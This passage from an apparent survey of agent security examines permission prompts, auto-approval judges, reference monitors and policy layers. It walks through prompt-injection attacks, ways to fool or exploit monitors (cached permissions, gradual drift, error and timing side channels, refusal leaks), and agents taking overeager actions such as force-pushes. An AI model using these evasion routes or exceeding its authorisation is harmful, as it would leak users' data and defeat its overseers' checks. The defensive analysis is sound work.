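Tool Filter often removed tools that seemed irrelevant to the request but were needed later. Progent can update its policy, but its policy-writing model made mistakes when assigning permissions among an average of 33 tools, and these accumulated until it had blocked almost every useful tool. The size of the resulting drop in task completion depends heavily on the model. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, when there was no attack, the agent completed 25.0% of tasks with Progent and 51.7% with no defense.

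The low attack success rates are weak evidence of good policies, because an agent that can do almost nothing for its user can also do little for an attacker. Li and colleagues attribute CaMeL's zero success rate for attacks to its fixed program, but missing policies may have contributed. *AutoDojo* (2026) left CaMeL out of its tests on these tasks because CaMeL would have needed extensive policies for each group of tasks.

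*AutoDojo* also classifies 18 of the 60 requests as fully specified, 30 as leaving some arguments open and 12 as leaving the action itself open. This seems to conflict with Li and colleagues' claim that every task requires replanning, although the two may define the terms differently. On *AutoDojo*'s count, a policy written from the request alone could be exact for fewer than a third of the tasks.

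Li and colleagues instructed the agents not to ask for confirmation, because many runs had stopped to wait for an answer. In normal use, a person could grant a missing permission.

### How carefully people approve

When an agent asks for permission, the user becomes the decision point. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93% of these prompts and paid less attention to each one as they saw more. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a newer figure of 97%. Most of the commands may have been safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which suggests they read some requests more closely than others.

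In an experiment, a research company had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Auto mode, which uses a model to approve actions, blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers blocked only six commands that auto mode missed, so requiring both approvals would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. However, Anthropic published these results when it made auto mode the default, and the testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose. Developers protecting their own production database might be more careful.

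Another remedy is to ask users for approval less often. When Anthropic added a sandbox that allowed routine work inside the project folder, permission prompts fell by 84%, but this figure doesn't show whether users read the remaining prompts more carefully. Experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users do, and they interrupt the agent more often. Automatic approval saves time, but the user may not interrupt until after a harmful action.

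Users also write policy when they turn exceptions into permanent rules or bypass permission checks, perhaps only to avoid prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that allowed some shell commands without a prompt. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% had rules such as "allow any Python program", which give the agent almost the same power. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

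### Approving a tool or an exact call

Even a careful approval can fail if it doesn't cover an action's arguments. In Dongol's example, Alice's assistant reads an attacker's email that tells the model to send some private data. Alice then approves a reply, but her approval permits the next use of Send without fixing its arguments, so the message the assistant sends can include the private data.

1. Alice approves her reply, which gives the assistant permission for one call to Send.
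2. Before the assistant sends the reply, the model obeys the attacker's instruction and calls Send with the private data.
3. The monitor finds an unused approval and allows the call.
4. The assistant tries to send Alice's reply, but the approval is gone, so the monitor refuses.

The attacker gets the private data, and Alice's reply never goes out. Dongol calls this arrangement *tool approval*.

*Call approval* fixes the exact arguments, so the monitor now refuses the injected call unless the private data is identical to the reply Alice approved. In that case, the injected call sends the approved text one step early and the planned call fails. Someone who sees only the contents and order of the messages can't tell this from normal operation, and Dongol proves that the agent in this example is relatively secure against such an attacker. Someone who can also time the messages learns whether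 the private data equals the reply. This leak is much smaller, but it could matter if the secret has only a few possible values, such as "yes" and "no".

Call approval requires Alice to judge the recipient and the whole message, not just the tool's name. This stops the substitution but doesn't help if she approves a dangerous call without reading it.

### Auto mode as a substitute for the user

Claude Code's auto mode uses a model behind the enforcement point. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how the original version made decisions.

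1. Fixed rules allow tools that only read or search, along with any narrow permissions the user has set.
2. File edits inside the project folder also go ahead, because the user can review them later through version control.
3. For other actions, a model reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls and makes a quick decision about whether to block.
4. If it flags an action, the model considers it again with written reasoning before the final verdict.

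The model doesn't receive the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to argue for an action. It doesn't receive tool results either, which keeps instructions hidden in them out of its input. But this also means that if the agent proposes to cancel job "abc123", the model can't determine whether the ID came from a database or the agent invented it.

The second look reduced the false alarm rate on 10,000 ordinary tool calls from 8.5% to 0.4%. It also raised the miss rate on real overeager actions from 6.6% to 17%, which gives the figure of 83% caught. Only 52 such actions were tested, and about nine got through, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%.

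In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model recognised the danger but misjudged what the user had authorised. A user who says "Clean up the PR" is asking for work on a proposed code change, but hasn't clearly permitted a force-push, which overwrites the repository's history. In effect, the model has to infer the policy for each action from the conversation, so it has the same problem as a model that writes rules in advance.

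*Measuring the Permission Gate* tested auto mode on 128 requests that left the target, scope or risk unclear. According to BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, auto mode missed 115 of 142 dangerous actions (81.0%). Some of the missed actions were file edits that never reached the model, but auto mode still missed 70.3% of the dangerous actions that did reach it. It also blocked 19.8% of the safe actions.

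The study deliberately used unclear requests, so these rates don't describe ordinary use. Another Claude model labelled the actions, with some human checking. When a request is unclear, calling an action "dangerous" already involves a judgement about what the user meant. Still, the contrast with Anthropic's 17% suggests that the judge is least reliable when the user's authorisation is unclear.

Anthropic has since given the model more information, such as whether a code repository is public. On a set of attacks created by Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

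Willison prefers a sandbox with fixed limits on files and network connections. He points out that auto mode's default exceptions let an agent install the packages listed in a project's requirements file. If the file doesn't pin a package's version, the agent could install a release that an attacker has compromised. A sandbox can limit what the package does, but it can't determine whether "clean up the PR" permits the agent to overwrite a repository it can legitimately access.

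### AgentBouncer

*AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) checks a coding agent's system calls before they run. Calls that match one of 60 fixed permissions, such as running ordinary system programs, need no model. For the rest, a model judges whether the access is safe and whether the task needs it. The model refuses an unsafe action even if the task seems to require it. The less necessary an action appears, the more certain the model must be that it is safe.

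Joos and Pradel combined 85 harmful goals with four ways of delivering them to the agent: instructions in the task, a malicious tool, a planted script, and code hidden in the project. Both the agent and the judge used GPT-5.6 Luna.

| Protection | Attack success | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 71.5% |
| Fixed permissions only | 0% | 8.2% |
| Fixed permissions and the model | 10.6% | 72.9% |

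With fixed permissions alone, AgentBouncer refused every request that wasn't on the list. This stopped all the attacks, but it also blocked the agent's writes to the project, which made coding tasks hard to complete. Adding the model restored the agent's usefulness, but 36 of the 340 attacks then succeeded.

Most of the successful attacks used actions that were not clearly harmful on their own, such as reading a sensitive file. Twenty attacks wrote malicious code to a file that runs when a user opens a shell, and 5 of them succeeded. The model received the file's name but not the text. Unlike auto mode, AgentBouncer also gives its judge the agent's explanation for the tool call, and an injected instruction can influence that explanation. Attacks that placed text in the user's task succeeded 14.1% of the time, compared with 7.1% for the others. All the attacks came from a fixed set, and none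 was adaptive.

On average, AgentBouncer added 47 seconds and about a third of a cent to each task. It made about 28,000 decisions per task but consulted the model for only 7.8 of them, deciding the rest from the fixed permissions and earlier verdicts.

### When a cached mistake becomes a standing permission

AgentBouncer caches the model's verdicts and reuses them if the same request occurs again during the task. This can help against repeated attempts, because the cache stores refusals too. Suppose the model has a 5% chance of wrongly allowing a request, independently each time. An attacker who repeats the request 20 times has a 64% chance of at least one success if the model judges every attempt afresh, but only a 5% chance if the first verdict is reused. However, a mistaken permission is also reused, so every later attempt succeeds.

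The cache can also extend permission from one file to a whole folder. It never extends refusals this way, so a mistaken extension gives an attacker more access with no offsetting gain in security. In one test, the model allowed a harmless command to read a file under `/sys`, which contains information about the computer, and extended the permission to all of `/sys`. A malicious tool later read a different file there, and the request never reached the model.

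That file contained only a memory setting, so the harm was slight, and the cache accounted for just 2 of the 36 successful attacks. The order of events was accidental here, but an attacker who controls a tool could have it make a harmless request first, hoping to gain access to the whole folder.

A cached verdict can also become wrong when a file changes. If the model allows a script to run and an attacker then rewrites the script, the cache will allow the new version to start. AgentBouncer still checks any new files or network addresses that the script tries to use, which limits the damage.

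AgentBouncer deletes the cache at the end of each task, so any mistakes in it don't carry over to the next one. A user's "don't ask again" can last much longer. Tsai and Bagdasarian also suggest saving generated policies for common situations, and a mistake in a saved policy would recur whenever the software reused it. In each case, a mistaken approval becomes a standing permission once the software applies it to a file, version or task that the judge never considered.

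An operator could tie a permission to a file's exact contents, let it expire with the task, and require a separate decision before extending it to a folder. If the operator removed the cache altogether and kept only the fixed permissions, AgentBouncer would need about 930 model calls per task. At the measured 3.3 seconds each, those calls would take around 51 minutes if they ran one after another.

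## Harms that a correct enforcement point still allows

An attacker or the model's own mistakes can still cause harm without breaking any rule, even when every covered action goes through the check, the policy matches its author's intent, and no approval stays valid after it has served its purpose.

### A permitted payment to the wrong supplier

Alice's assistant is allowed to pay approved suppliers up to $500 a day. She asks it to pay for an order of paper, and it sends $480 to Northgate Print instead of Northgate Paper. Both are approved suppliers and the amount is below the limit, so the check correctly allows the payment. A provenance rule could have blocked the call if the model picked the wrong name because of a stranger's email, but not if it confused two names in the company's own records.

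The limit still caps the loss. If nobody notices the mistake and it recurs every day, the company loses at most $15,000 in 30 days.

*AgentKernel* treats a poor decision that complies with the policy as a reliability problem, not a security violation. That boundary is sensible for a theorem, but an attacker who can influence the model may be able to cause such decisions on purpose. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses* left such attacks out of its test of Progent and names testing them as the next step.

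### Checking whether a value is plausible

Comparing an action with independent knowledge of the world can catch more of these cases. *ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) does this for agents that schedule maintenance on machines such as jet engines. A prediction model uses sensor readings to estimate how many more cycles an engine can run, and the agent uses the estimate to decide whether to order maintenance. An attacker who tampers with the readings can make a healthy engine appear to have three cycles left. Rules about tools and provenance allow the resulting work order because it uses a permitted tool and the number comes from the company's own sensors.

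ConfGuard's first check relies on the fact that wear doesn't reverse. An engine's remaining life never rises, and it falls by at most one cycle for each cycle of use. If the engine had 100 cycles left ten cycles ago, it should have about 90 now. The check takes the last 30 estimates it accepted, adjusts each for the cycles since then, and finds the median. If the new estimate is too far from what this history allows, a person has to decide. An attacker who wants to avoid detection can therefore shift an estimate by at most

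*m* + τ

where *m* is the distance from the honest estimate to the limit set by physics and the engine's history, and τ is the check's tolerance.

The second check compares the agent's decision with a fixed rule. The rule orders immediate maintenance only if the whole estimated range for the engine's remaining life is below 25 cycles, and no action only if the whole range is above 60. Suppose the range is 42 to 98 cycles, so the rule calls for an inspection. A planted service bulletin leads the agent to order an immediate replacement while truthfully reporting an estimate of 70 cycles. A check on the number alone would pass the order, but ConfGuard rejects it because the decision doesn't match the rule.

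Arunkumar and colleagues tested the system on simulated engine data, with Qwen3-14B as the agent. The table gives attack success rates. The rates for tampered sensors include only cases in which a harmful decision was possible.

| Protection | Planted text changes the urgency | Planted text changes another field, such as a part number | Tampered sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt containing the rule | 29% | 18% | 54% |
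| Same prompt and a provenance monitor | 29% | 0% | 54% |
| Same prompt and ConfGuard's decision check | 0% | 18% | 88% |
| Same prompt and both ConfGuard checks | 0% | 16% | 12% |
| All of these | 0% | 0% | 12% |

When used alone, the decision check made the sensor attack more successful. Without the check, the agent sometimes ignored the rule and ordered an inspection, which happened to be safe. The check worked as specified, but on false readings, so it rejected those orders and directed the agent to the decision that the rule required for those readings.

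The zeros for urgency follow from the design, because the check rejects exactly what Arunkumar and colleagues count as a successful attack. They say so and treat those results as a test of the software. By contrast, the 12% is a measured rate for a check that can fail.

A patient attacker can do much better against the first check by shifting the estimate a little at a time, because each accepted estimate becomes part of the history used to judge the next. In a test with an idealised attacker, this led to false alarms on 63.8% of readings from healthy engines. Updating the history only at an inspection every 25 cycles reduced the figure to 48.0%. A contact list that the assistant can edit has the same weakness, since the attacker can write to the records that the rule relies on.

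A company can compare an invoice with its purchase order and delivery record. This comparison would catch the payment to Northgate Print, as long as the supplier and the assistant can't change either record, but it wouldn't catch a delivery of poor-quality paper.

### Text that a person acts on

An agent can also do harm without making a harmful tool call. Suppose an attacker's email leads the assistant to write in its summary, "Your supplier has changed banks. Use the new account below." Alice then logs in to her bank and sends the money herself. A monitor on the assistant can't stop this payment, because the assistant didn't make it. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses* reports that CaMeL's designers explicitly say it does not aim to prevent such harms, and predicts that the problem will grow as people act on more of what agents write.

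Provenance labels help only a little. Any summary of a stranger's email is untrusted, so a rule that kept untrusted text off Alice's screen would block every such summary she asked for. The software can display a warning or show the original email beside the summary, and fixed rules can remove links and images, but none of this shows whether the sentence about the bank is true. A summary can also mislead by omitting something, such as a deadline, which no list of forbidden statements would catch.

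Misleading text can also undermine human approval. Call approval shows Alice the exact recipient and amount, but the false summary may still persuade her to approve a payment she should reject.

A company can sometimes prevent the harm at a later enforcement point. For example, its payment system could refuse any new bank account until the supplier confirms it through a phone number already on file. The rule would apply to Alice as well as her assistant. Decisions such as whom to hire or which medical advice to follow don't pass through a system like this, so there is no similar place to check them.

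### Leaks through errors and timing

A *side channel* carries information through a program's observable behaviour instead of the contents of its messages. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses* reports that CaMeL's designers demonstrated two working side channels in their own system. They also discussed a timing channel, which their implementation mitigates.

One of the demonstrated leaks is an indirect dependency, as in the earlier program that sent "1" or "0". The number of actions can also reveal private data. Suppose a program fetches the same public web page once for each of Alice's unpaid bills. The page's owner can count the requests and learn how many unpaid bills she has, even though the requests are identical and contain nothing private.

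The other attack uses errors to leak private data. Suppose the assistant acknowledges every email it processes, and the quarantined model reads each one alongside notes that contain Alice's account number. An attacker's email could tell the model to cause an error only if the number is 50,000,000 or more. If the error stops the program, the attacker gets no acknowledgement and learns that the number is in the upper half of its range.

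Tallam and Miller point out that such an error reveals one bit per run. An eight-digit number has 10⁸ possible values, which is fewer than 2²⁷, so 27 well-chosen emails could be enough to recover it.

They recommend returning errors as ordinary values, so the program continues the same way whether or not something failed. To hide timing differences, they suggest making every sensitive operation take as long as the slowest possible case. This is practical for short cryptographic calculations, but it could make an assistant very slow. If a model call can take from 1 to 20 seconds, every call would have to take 20.

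Random delays add less overhead than transmission at a constant rate, but they are less reliable at preventing leaks. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (2026) cites earlier work on network traffic in which random delays and adaptive padding still leaked information, and only constant-rate transmission defeated a determined observer.

The monitor in that paper also limits how much information can leave through an exit point, even if the agent encodes it in an unknown way. If an attacker could learn only 10 bits about Alice's account number, about 98,000 of the 100 million possible numbers would still fit what the attacker knows. The limit has to apply to the total leaked for as long as the number is secret, because 10 bits a day could reveal all of it in three days.

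Formal guarantees often exclude some of these leaks. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) criticises FIDES's confidentiality guarantee for ignoring cases where private data determines which steps a program takes. The calculus's own guarantee covers those cases, but not information revealed by whether the program finishes. *PerMIT*'s guarantee excludes leaks through both timing and whether a program finishes.

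Information can also leak into a protected part of a system. In PerMIT, an attacker can choose how much material to make the system save, so an error about a full memory store could carry a signal to a component that PerMIT shields from untrusted content. The proof excludes this leak by assuming that the system behaves the same however full the store is, which the operator has to ensure.

### What a refusal reveals

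A monitor's refusals can leak information too. *Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) describes an injected instruction to read `/etc/shadow`, the file in which Linux stores password hashes. The monitor refuses the read, and the agent then emails the attacker that the file exists. The email contains nothing from the file, so a monitor that tracks only returned data would not detect the leak. An attacker can repeat this with many files to learn what the system protects, or have a harmless tool encode the results before the agent sends them.

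The information a refusal reveals depends on the data the rule checks. In Chinaei's example, the monitor refuses because the path matches a forbidden pattern, and it would refuse the same request if the file didn't exist. The refusal therefore reveals part of the policy but nothing about the file. The earlier monitor's refusals revealed private data because it blocked messages containing the last four digits of Alice's account number.

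Operators can remove some of these leaks by returning the same response for a missing file and a forbidden one. But the agent would then lose the explanations that Progent and FORGE include with their refusals.

### Recording a refusal as a cause

Chinaei's Agentic Reference Monitor (ARM) sits between the agent and its tools and keeps a graph of calls, returned data and refusals. It treats each refusal as a possible cause of what the agent does next.

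1. When the agent proposes a call, ARM adds it to the graph and links it to the data it uses.
2. If the monitor refused the preceding call, ARM also links that refusal to the new call. It labels the link "counterfactual", because the agent might have acted differently without the refusal.
3. ARM follows the links backwards. It refuses the new call if any source is insufficiently trusted, or if a counterfactual link leads to the call.
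4. If ARM allows the call, it records the result and can give each field its own trust level. If it refuses, it records the refusal and the reason.

In the test, ARM blocked the email about the password file. It also blocked an untrusted payment instruction that had passed through a formatting tool, and a message to an untrusted address in an otherwise trusted contact record. A simpler monitor, which checked only whether a value had appeared earlier in the session, allowed all three.

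Chinaei built the three scenarios by hand to demonstrate these features and deliberately kept the comparison monitor minimal. The test shows that the graph can represent these attacks, but it doesn't measure how often ARM would block legitimate work.

That rate could be high, because the counterfactual link depends only on the order of events. The monitor can't detect what the model inferred from a refusal. If Alice's assistant requests a forbidden file by mistake and then tries to send Ben a harmless reply, ARM refuses the reply. Chinaei also concedes that ARM can miss an attacker who waits or passes the information through several steps.

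The published algorithm may be stricter than described here. Read literally, it records the refusal of Ben's reply as a new refusal, links that to the next call, refuses that call too, and so on until the session ends. The prototype presumably avoids this, since otherwise waiting would not help an attacker, but the published description doesn't explain how.

### One check or several

Putting every decision in one place makes a system easier to audit. ARM's enforcement code is about 910 lines of Python, short enough for a reviewer to read, and one log contains every verdict. But an attacker who takes over the enforcement process controls every rule in it. If the process crashes, the operator must either stop all the agent's work or let actions through unchecked. A mistake in a shared rule affects every agent that uses it.

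An attacker can also make a working check unusable. In ConfGuard's tests, tampering with the sensors to raise as many alarms as possible sent 96.1% of decisions to people. The system made no wrong decisions in those cases, but it stopped doing useful work, and staff time cost an estimated $43 per decision.

Adding layers can limit such damage, but only if the layers fail independently. Chinaei lists having no single point of failure among ARM's goals. ARM applies four checks, any of which can refuse a call: fixed limits, the graph check, limits based on each tool's input format, and the operator's own rules. Chinaei concludes that an attacker must evade all four at once.

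The test contradicts this. When Chinaei replaced the graph check with the simpler monitor and kept the other layers, all three attacks succeeded. The other layers allowed the harmful calls, so the attacker didn't need to evade them. All four layers also run in the same proxy, so an attacker who compromises or bypasses the proxy defeats them all.

*AgentKernel* protects agents' identities, the text they read, their memories and their actions, using a different mechanism for each. The paper acknowledges that these mechanisms are not fully independent, because they share provenance information. A false identity can give a text too much trust, which can lead to a wrong label in memory and then to overly broad permissions. The registry that issues identities is a single point of trust, since anyone who stole its signing key could forge an identity for any agent.

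AgentKernel's trusted base also includes two classifiers built on language models. One screens incoming text, and the other checks whether an action fits the user's goal. The paper acknowledges both in its discussion of limitations but omits them from its formal list of trusted components. ARM avoids classifier errors by using only fixed rules, but it puts them all in one process.

### Which layers add a guarantee

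A second layer provides a backup guarantee when it enforces the same property by separate means. Suppose the monitor enforces Alice's $500 limit under assumption *A*₁, and her bank enforces the same limit under assumption *A*₂. The limit holds if either assumption is true. If the layers enforce different properties, both properties hold only when *A*₁ and *A*₂ are both true. If one assumption fails, the property that depends on the other still holds.

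A classifier can only lower the rate of harm, and by less if its errors overlap with those of the other checks.

| Addition to the monitor with a $500 limit | What it adds | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The bank enforces the same limit | A backup for the same guarantee | Faults in both, or a shared setting that an attacker changes |
| A rule that every payment must match a purchase order | A separate guarantee about what the company pays for | False or altered purchase orders |
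| A second copy of the monitor | Continued service if the first copy crashes | Any mistake in the shared code or rules |
| A classifier for suspicious invoices | A lower rate of bad payments | An invoice that looks normal |

One layer of AgentKernel guarantees that when one agent delegates a task to another, the second agent's signed permissions are a subset of the first's. A careless policy can't exceed those permissions, whereas an ordinary policy engine would apply the mistake because nothing else limits the policy. The protection depends on the registry's key and on the first agent's permissions not being too broad.

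AgentKernel consults an action classifier when its fixed rules don't settle a case. The classifier can approve actions as well as refuse them, so a wrong approval can allow a harmful action. The operating system then restricts the tool to a list of permitted files and network addresses, but that list comes from the same evaluation and may reflect the classifier's mistake. The agent's signed permissions, which don't depend on the classifier, still limit what the action can do.
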